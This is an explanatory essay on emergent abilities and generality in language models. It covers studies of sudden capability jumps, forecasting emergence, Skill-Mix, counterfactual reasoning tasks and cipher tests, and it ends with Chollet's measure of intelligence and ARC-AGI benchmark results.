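Zhao and colleagues mainly argue that both sides of the dispute have neglected luck. Training begins from random weights, so two runs with the same design and data can end differently. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times for each network size. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. Larger networks succeeded more often.

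Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and that the chance of success rises over five model sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then climbs steadily, from about 14% to about 82%. But developers of large models can usually afford only one run of each size. Their scores would all be close to 5% or 90%, and the size at which scores appeared to jump would depend on luck. Zhao and colleagues did find a true minimum size below which no run succeeded, but most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

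In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside models when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of small public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a string that had already appeared once. All ten training runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some runs of the smaller models never did. When a model learned it, its probability of giving the right token jumped within a short stretch of training.

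The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Some attention units, called heads, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the preceding token, or on the place in the first copy of the string where the continuation could be found. The researchers took the last saved version of the model from before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from after the jump. This recovered most of the missing performance.

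So at least some jumps involve an identifiable change inside the model, which we would not expect from the marking explanation alone. But this evidence comes from a simple ability, copying a string.

### Predicting a jump

If emergent abilities can't be predicted from smaller models, evaluators could be caught out by the next model, and several groups have tried to do better. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from models that still perform at chance. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. They found that it makes the ability appear in weaker models than before, and that more examples shift the starting point further. By fine-tuning small models on different numbers of examples, they fitted a curve:

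E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the training loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then extended the curve down to the few examples a user might put in a prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues checked the method on models whose results were already known. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict when an ability would begin to appear from models that had used about a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point. On two other tests, they needed models that had used about half. OpenAI had made predictions from models that used a thousandth of the computation, but for abilities that had already begun to appear, so forecasting an ability before it appears is evidently much harder. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models,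 which had at most 70 billion weights, would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights, but they had no way to check this.

Fine-tuning also complicates the definition of emergence. If a small model can do a task after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, it may have lacked the ability before, or it may only have needed better elicitation. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there.

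Another approach is to look inside the model for a sign that appears before the ability does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that in Pythia models, attention heads that attend to the preceding token form before the model becomes able to copy. The researchers fixed their thresholds and predictions in advance, then examined two generations of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first, the early sign was present after 8 billion tokens of training and the ability by 12 billion. In the second, the sign was present after 1 billion and the ability by 21 billion. Every prediction held in both generations. One small Pythia model partly lost the ability later in training.

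This is a good test because nobody could adjust the predictions afterwards. But the researchers knew which ability to expect and which sign came before it, whereas an evaluator watching for an unfamiliar ability would know neither. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a capability may appear suddenly even while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. Testing a half-trained model therefore gives limited assurance about what the finished one can do.

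### One ability behind many

Sheng Lu and colleagues have proposed that two simpler skills explain most of the abilities on the list. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, larger models are predictably better at in-context learning, which means using the examples in a prompt to work out what to do. Training on instructions also makes larger models better at following them. A model with these two skills would improve on many tasks at once, and researchers might record each improvement as a separate emergent ability.

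If Lu's argument is right, the list of 137 is much less impressive, because its entries are repeated measurements of one or two skills rather than independent evidence. However, in-context learning is a fairly general skill. A system that could learn any task from a few examples would be close to what most people mean by generally intelligent. The question is then how unfamiliar a task can be before the examples stop helping.

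### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling a jump in performance "emergence", a word they reserve for the formation of a new, simpler internal representation. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence need not be abrupt, and a jump can happen without it. For example, nobody would call it emergence when a computer program does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop and then works perfectly.

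Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison with physical phase transitions, such as water freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of separately adjusted weights with a huge amount of text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. The more of an ability that training puts in, the weaker the case for calling it emergent. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, by contrast treats the phase transition in language models as more than a metaphor and credits the 2022 definition with making it rigorous. But that definition concerns only performance, so meeting it doesn't establish the internal reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

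One of Krakauer and colleagues' better candidates for emergence is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown, without any increase in the network's size. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because a later study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics".

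They then distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if it can do a particular task because of a compact internal representation that it formed itself. Emergent intelligence is the use of such representations, with small changes, across a broad range of problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists apply by analogy to gravity, electrostatics and sound. They say that a gifted mathematician does "more with less", whereas a language model that gains abilities one after another from ever more data does "more with more". In their view, language models had shown at best emergent capability.

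The distinction is useful because it prevents anyone from inferring intelligence just from the number of capabilities a system has. But it also makes efficiency part of the definition, and a system that needed enormous resources to handle many kinds of unfamiliar task would still be general. The part of the account relevant to generality is transfer, meaning whether learning from one problem helps a system with a different one.

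### A jump as evidence of generality

A sudden rise with scale should, on its own, barely change anyone's estimate of whether a system has general intelligence, because narrow systems easily produce one too. The tiny models trained on copies of a mathematics test showed a jump through memorisation alone. The p^L calculation applies to recalled answers as much as to worked-out ones, since a model that half remembers a ten-token answer will almost never reproduce all of it.

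Smooth improvement isn't evidence of narrowness either. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3 and PaLM, given only a prompt, beat the best specialised systems on several tests of question answering and arithmetic reasoning. Those gains grew smoothly and predictably with model size, so they need not count as emergent. But one system outperforming several specialised systems at their own tasks seems more relevant to generality than a system suddenly becoming able to unscramble words.

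Several unrelated abilities that appeared together would be more interesting. Scores on Du and colleagues' four tests all began to improve at a loss of about 2.2, but the tests cover only two kinds of task: one test is a translation of another, and the remaining two are similar exams. A shared skill, such as using the examples in the prompt, could account for improvement on both kinds. The models might also have seen much of the relevant material in training. A graph of scores against size can't show whether they did, so Skill-Mix, a 2023 test, asks models for combinations of skills that their training text is unlikely to contain.

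## GPT-4 on tasks its training text is unlikely to contain

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's training text. Anyone who wanted to know whether GPT-4's abilities went beyond that text had to find tasks it was unlikely to contain. Researchers at Microsoft improvised odd tasks and relied on their own judgement of what was new. A group at Princeton and Google DeepMind drew tasks at random from a set of combinations so large that the training text could not have covered most of them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but both approaches apply just as well to newer models.

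### A unicorn drawn in code

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, tested GPT-4 before its public release and described their trials in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They mostly avoided standard benchmarks because they had to assume that GPT-4 might have seen all of them in training, and because a fixed set of questions in one field can't show how widely its abilities range. Instead, they made up tasks and asked follow-up questions, much as a psychologist might interview someone.

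In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck recalls waking one night and asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, because his three-year-old daughter loved them. GPT-4 could only write text, so he asked for it in TikZ, a language for describing pictures as shapes at given coordinates. The unicorn was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and the other parts you would expect. Bubeck was struck that the model had drawn "the concept of a unicorn".

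The researchers repeated the request three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings became more sophisticated. To check that GPT-4 was not just reproducing a memorised drawing, they removed the horn from its code and asked it to put the horn back. GPT-4 placed it on the head. Recalling a drawing would not have been enough for this, because GPT-4 had to work out from a list of coordinates which shapes formed the head. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could relate code to the parts of a picture, though it comes from drawings of a single animal.

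Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*, the grid of eggs was the sign of common sense in this answer. An earlier version of ChatGPT had proposed balancing the eggs on the nail.

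Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete version of artificial general intelligence.

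The researchers also reported serious weaknesses. GPT-4 invented facts and made mistakes in short sums that it could solve if it wrote out the steps. It produced text one word at a time and could not go back to revise, so it did badly when the start of an answer depended on the end. For example, it struggled to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first and still made sense. The definition of intelligence the researchers had chosen included planning and learning from experience. They admitted that GPT-4's planning was doubtful and that it arguably did not learn from experience, because its weights did not change as people used it.

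### Objections to the Sparks study

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the most basic objection in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. OpenAI had revealed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so nobody could test the claim that it had a form of general intelligence. Marcus called this "substituting press releases for science". The objection is strongest against the claim that the tasks were novel. The web contains a vast amount of TikZ code, including drawings of animals, so TikZ unicorns may be less rare than a researcher who has never seen one would reasonably guess. The horn test makes copying a less likely explanation for one drawing, but most of the other examples had no such check.

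The choice of examples is another problem. If researchers try 100 improvised tasks and a model has a 10% chance of an impressive answer on each, they will collect about ten impressive answers. Those could fill a striking paper even though the model usually fails. *Sparks* also reported many failures, but it gave no success rate for most of its improvised tasks. It acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal, and defended it as a first step.

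Outsiders could not rerun the trials to find the missing rates, because the Microsoft group had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained further before releasing it. If the public version drew a worse unicorn, that would be little evidence about the original.

### Combining skills at random

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used a count, rather than a researcher's impression, to judge novelty. They chose 101 language skills with a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each task, they drew k skills and one topic at random. They gave the model a definition and an example of each skill, and it had to write a sensible text on the topic that showed all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

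One k = 4 task asked for a text about duelling that combined self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is mostly true of a group to one member). GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who claimed that his victory was as certain as the fall of an object, that he was nimble like most duellists of his reputation, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. GPT-4 used four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when asked to check its answer. The researchers tried some of the k = 4 tasks themselves and took more than seven minutes per task on average.

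Each text could earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 did most of the marking, including for its own texts, and the researchers checked samples. They also ran a stricter version that left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it. The table shows how often the models earned full marks.

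| Skills (k) | Possible combinations of skills and topic | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 505,000 | 94% | 95% | 53% |
| 3 | 17 million | 68% | 66% | 20% |
| 4 | 408 million | 52% | 48% | 8% |
| 5 | 7.9 billion | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| 6 | 127 billion | 29% | 8% | not tested |

These rates are higher than they would be for single texts, because each model wrote three texts for every combination and only the best one counted. If the three attempts were independent and all combinations equally hard, a rate of 36% would mean that a single text earned full marks about 14% of the time.

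Scores also depended on the grader. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat got full marks on 28% of the two-skill tasks when GPT-4 graded its answers, and on 90% when it graded them itself. Human graders were not clearly better, since five language researchers who graded the same texts disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average.

Some models that had done well on popular benchmarks did poorly on Skill-Mix. Xwin-LM-70B had just overtaken GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but on four-skill tasks it earned full marks only 9% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4. Yu and colleagues suspected that some developers had trained their models for the leaderboards at the expense of general writing ability.

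### Why a model might learn combinations it never saw

Arora and Goyal, two members of the Skill-Mix group, had already given a theoretical reason to expect this ability in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They represent language as a network that links short texts to the skills a reader needs to understand them. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on comprehension questions about texts linked to that skill, and its competence at a set of skills as its success rate on questions about texts linked to all of them.

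Their theory takes as given how a model's loss falls as developers enlarge the model and its training text. One published formula is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the model's own shortcomings, and multiplying N and D by ten cuts each of them roughly in half. Arora and Goyal assume that the model's comprehension errors fall in step with these shortcomings.

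The theory predicts that such a tenfold increase lets a model combine about twice as many skills equally well. The proof uses random graphs, but simple arithmetic conveys the idea. If a model misapplies each skill 5% of the time, it will fail on about 10% of texts that need two skills. If the error rate halves to 2.5%, it will fail on about 10% of texts that need four.

With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion sets of four, far more than any training text could illustrate. A model that handles even a tenth of them must therefore have learned to handle sets that were not in its training text. The argument assumes that texts mix skills at random. If writers used only certain skills together, a model could lower its loss without learning to combine the others. The theory is also about understanding texts, whereas Skill-Mix tests writing.

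### Could GPT-4 have seen the combinations?

There are 79,208,745 ways to choose five skills from 101, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion combinations. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences, so the number of combinations alone doesn't show that GPT-4 hasn't seen them. Showing that also requires an estimate of how rarely the skills and topics occur together.

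For the stricter version, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, then on average

sentences per combination ≤ 0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50 billion

This gives about 4.7 at k = 4, so GPT-4 could have seen every combination of four skills. At k = 5 it gives 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations appear in the text, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it had memorised an answer for every combination in the text, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points, over a third of its successes, must have come from combinations it had not seen. At k = 6 the limit is 0.1% and the success rate was 8%, so nearly all of the successes must have come from unseen combinations.

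The result for five skills is fragile. The limit depends on the fifth power of the skills' frequency, so if the skills were 20% more common than estimated, it would rise from 7% to 17% and exceed GPT-4's score of 12%. The limit also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers confirmed only for pairs. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 on much more text than RedPajama contains, and ten times as much would raise the limit to about 70%. The stricter scores seem to come from those of the original 100 combinations that had no common skills, which would leave around 39 at k = 5. In that case, 12% means about five successes, and a model that succeeded only on the 7% of combinations it had seen would do at least that well by luck about 13% of the time.

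The result for six skills is much more robust. Ten times as much text would raise the limit only to 1%. The 8% may represent only three successes, but even three would be very surprising for a model that could only copy. The main remaining doubt is whether GPT-4 graded those few texts correctly.

### A new combination need not require a new ability

Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a system that stitches together language from its training data without understanding it. They define a model as more than a stochastic parrot if it correctly uses combinations of skills and topic that were not in its training text. The six-skill result probably meets that definition, but it rules out only the copying of whole answers.

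A program that stored one sentence for each of the 101 skills, with a gap for the topic, could produce a text for any of the 127 billion combinations of six skills and a topic. Almost all of these texts would be new. The number of combinations grows enormously with k, the number of skills combined, but the program would never need more than its 101 sentences. It would earn few full marks, though, because its texts would usually be one sentence too long and their sentences might not make sense together. Skill-Mix is hard because it requires short, coherent texts, and it tests whether a model can fit familiar devices into them.

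Later studies suggest that models can learn to combine skills with fairly little training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned small models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) took a model with only 3 billion weights that was poor at two of the logical skills and taught it each one separately from 300 examples, storing each skill as a new token in its vocabulary. When a prompt contained both tokens, the model usually showed both skills in one text, although it had never been trained on them together.

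Skill-Mix is good evidence of an ability that memorised answers can't explain. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a system could combine familiar writing skills freely and still fail at tasks that follow an unfamiliar rule.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one of the usual assumptions in tasks that GPT-4 did well. For example, 45 + 28 is 73 in base 10, but 74 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine. Someone who has only memorised base-10 sums cannot work out the second answer, because it requires applying the procedure for addition in a different base.

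A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the change, so Wu and colleagues asked simpler questions about each new rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's results on six of the 11 tasks when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
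| Predicting what Python programs do | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Reversed rule for one attribute | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Drawing objects in code | Upside down | 86% | 51% | 99% |

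The chess result is close to the 50% that guessing would give. In the drawing task, GPT-4 often failed to turn the object upside down as instructed, or produced a simpler and worse picture. A unicorn was one of the objects it had trouble drawing upside down. This suggests that GPT-4's grasp of the picture was weaker than an upright drawing implied, though it doesn't contradict the horn test.

Changing the rule can also make a task harder. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But GPT-4 generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Familiarity explains that pattern better than difficulty does. Wu and colleagues did not test people, who would probably also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to hurry.

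Putting 16 solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on base-9 addition from 39% to 88%, closing most of the gap with base 10. The 39% score had therefore underestimated what it could do. Across the tasks, models that did better on the usual versions also tended to do better on the changed ones, so at least part of what they had learned carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

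### Ciphers that differ only in how common they are

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues largely avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by using shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

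GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts and under 3% on each of the other 22. Some of its wrong answers were fluent. For example, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when given a sentence, encoded with a shift of 12, about something that was "not exactly planned from the beginning".

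Even with the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4 got 51% of sentences right when the answer was ordinary English and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. To explain this, McCoy and colleagues describe decoding as a problem in probability:

P(answer given the cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text given the answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits the cipher text exactly, so how common that answer is shouldn't matter. But a language model estimates the fit imperfectly. Suppose it rates the fit of the correct answer at 0.6 and the fit of a wrong answer at 0.1. If the wrong answer is ten times as common in English, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives it a score of 1, compared with 0.6 for the correct answer.

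A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could almost certainly decode a shift of 2. GPT-4's success on the common shifts was therefore poor evidence that it could use the general method. This matters for the Sparks study too, because a researcher who happened to try a shift of 3 would have been impressed.

### Newer models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did almost as well on rare versions of their tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9%. However, its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the answers were less probable, it also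 did worse with a shift of 12 than with the more common shift of 13, and it used far more tokens on the rarer shift even where its accuracy was the same.

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from how models are prompted. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better instructions for later models. On shift ciphers, the biggest gains came on the rare shifts. The researchers suspect the new instructions helped because they explained how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. But GPT-4o got worse, often because it confused the positions of "s" and "t".

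Studies from 2025 found much larger failures when researchers altered well-known puzzles. In one such puzzle, a farmer needs seven trips to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river because his boat holds only one of them at a time. If the boat can hold all three, he needs one trip, but a model that recites the usual solution will still answer seven. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were close to perfect on the originals and did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the stock solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous puzzles to make them trivially easy, and every model did significantly worse on the easy versions, including the newest reasoning models of the time.

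*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found the same with subtly changed school problems. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60%, and longer reasoning did not seem to help. But models that did well on the originals also tended to do well on the changed problems, with a correlation of about 0.72.

These puzzles show that the models relied on recall, but each altered question looks almost exactly like a famous one, so the memorised answer gets in the way. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although they know that it was Noah. A really unfamiliar task has no memorised answer to interfere, so failing these puzzles is weaker evidence of how a model would handle such a task.

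Tests based on programming languages depend less on famous questions. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small language based on C. Several models could use the rules when the symbols had their normal meanings, but performance fell sharply when the researchers changed those meanings. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) asked models whether a program broke the rules of its language and, if so, which rule. The models did especially badly when the researchers swapped or disguised familiar keywords.

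In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) report the widest gap. The best of five leading models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but the models solved only 0% to 11% of them in five obscure languages. Any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in these languages, but the solution may be much harder to write. Brainfuck, for instance, has eight commands, none of which multiplies two numbers. Most professional programmers would also do badly in it at first, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

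Because leading models can still fail at tasks people find simple, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives them elementary tasks and measures whether they succeed every time, across repeated runs and close variants. This standard is strict because occasional slips add up. A model with a 97% chance of getting each variant right would get five independent variants all right only about 86% of the time. GPT-4's fall from 98% to 39% in base 9 was far too large to come from occasional slips.

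Newer models' better results on the 2023 tasks are hard to interpret, because those tasks are now public and developers can generate unlimited practice problems in base 9 or with rare ciphers. Yu and colleagues anticipated this problem and released only 10 of their 101 skills and 10 of their 100 topics. The ARC-AGI puzzles also have hidden test sets, and each puzzle uses a new rule that the solver must work out from a few examples.

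## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles that each use a new rule

Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. A person who plays well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from rules that programmers wrote into it, or from practice on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. With enough built-in knowledge or data, developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a task they know about. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

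François Chollet's paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" proposes defining and measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. The paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Researchers now call this set ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format.

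### The formula for skill-acquisition efficiency

In words, Chollet's formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

He defines the last three terms using S, the shortest computer program that solves the task. H(S) is the length of S. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from the input X, so it measures how much of S is missing from X.

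- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts: [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] ÷ H(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant information in each step of practice that is new to the system, added up over all the steps and divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing from the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice: H(S | starting system, simplest practice program) ÷ H(S).
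- Scope is the set of tasks over which the formula averages.

The full version is

I = average over tasks in scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here ω is the value of the task and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The sum covers every course of practice C that brings the system to that level, with each course weighted by its probability p(C). A system that reaches the level only some of the time therefore loses credit.

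A task has high generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples needs a lot of changing to work in the test. Suppose a program sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the next point is at −0.1 and labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

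The table compares three imaginary systems that learn the same task to the same level.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Solution mostly built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three systems the same score. The second system's skill came from knowledge its developers built in, which raises the priors and lowers the difficulty, because the system has less left to work out. The third system got its skill from data and needed to see the same information several times. The formula counts that information again each time the system fails to absorb it.

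Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The formula also measures how efficiently a system learns within a scope of tasks, not how broad that scope is, so a system that learned one narrow kind of task very efficiently could score well. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a mostly sympathetic reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not claim more than that, and wrote that many definitions may be valid and that he wanted one researchers could use.

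### Tasks that are new to the developers too

In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that Evans had already solved the puzzles in the abstract and written his solution down as code. Evans knew this kind of problem in advance, even if the particular drawings were new to the program.

In Chollet's terms, system-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered, and developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations that its developers have not encountered either. Developer-aware generalisation is the stricter standard because it treats the developers' knowledge as part of the system. If an engineer studies 500 photographs and writes rules for sorting them, only photographs the engineer has not seen can test whether the rules generalise.

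This is why ARC's designers keep some of the puzzles secret, and why people wrote most of them by hand. If one program had generated all the puzzles, a developer could work out how the program made them and build a solver based on that.

### A puzzle worked from examples to answer

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids (3.3 pairs on average in the original set) and then an input without its output. The solver has to produce the missing grid exactly, including its height and width. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 and use up to ten colours. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

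```
            Input         Output

Example 1   R R . . .     . . . . .
            R . . . B     . . . . .
            . . . . .     R R . . .
            . . . . .     R . . . .

Example 2   R R . . .     . . . . .
            . . . B B     . . . . .
            . . . B B     . . . B B
            . . . . .     . . . B B

Test        G G G . .         ?
            . . . . .
            . . . . R
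            . . . . R
```

In the first example, the red shape stays and the blue square disappears. The rule might be to keep the red shape, the upper one or the one on the left. The second example rules out all three, because the shape that stays is blue, lower down and on the right. In both examples, the larger shape stays.

The remaining shape also falls to the bottom of the grid, dropping two rows in the first example and one in the second. It falls in one piece. If the red squares had fallen separately, the one on the right would have landed in the bottom row. So the rule is to keep the largest shape and let it fall to the bottom. In the test, green has three squares and red has two, so the answer is a grid that is empty except for three green squares at the left of the bottom row.

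Solving this takes some prior knowledge. You have to see touching squares of one colour as an object, compare small numbers, and know what it means for something to fall until it meets an edge. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to core knowledge, the basic concepts that developmental psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. His list covers objects and how they persist or touch, goals, numbers up to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world, so that a machine and a person can start from similar knowledge. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists don't know exactly what is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

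A solver that guesses at random has almost no chance of passing, because even if it knows the size of the grid, there are 10^20 ways to fill a 4-by-5 grid with ten colours. A narrow system that passes must therefore have some way of finding rules, or have seen the answers.

### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the organisers split ARC-AGI-1's 200 hidden puzzles into two equal sets in 2024, and ARC-AGI-2 has the same kinds of sets.

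| | Training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The semi-private puzzles are for commercial models that run on their owners' computers. The set is only semi-private because those companies have to receive the puzzles over the internet. The private puzzles are for contest entries, which the organisers run without an internet connection. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an ARC-AGI-2 entry gets at most 12 hours on four graphics processors for the 240 hidden puzzles. Solvers have two attempts at each test grid, and a puzzle with two test grids earns half a point if they get only one right. The contest's "public leaderboard" is confusingly named, because its scores come from the semi-private puzzles.

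Hidden sets make it hard to memorise the test, but people can still practise the format. Chollet wanted a benchmark that nobody could practise for in advance, but Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The rule of a hidden puzzle is new mainly because it combines familiar concepts in a new way, much like a Skill-Mix task.

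### Results on ARC-AGI-1

In 2019 Chollet believed that no existing machine-learning technique could make progress on ARC. He gave the puzzles to three people with high IQs, working separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024.

A 2024 competition called ARC Prize offered $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the competition. A separate leaderboard allowed large commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computation, but its scores were similar.

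On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model like o1. An unreleased version of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles at about $20 per puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which would have cost roughly $3,400 per puzzle at the same price per unit of computation. OpenAI had trained this version on part of the public training set.

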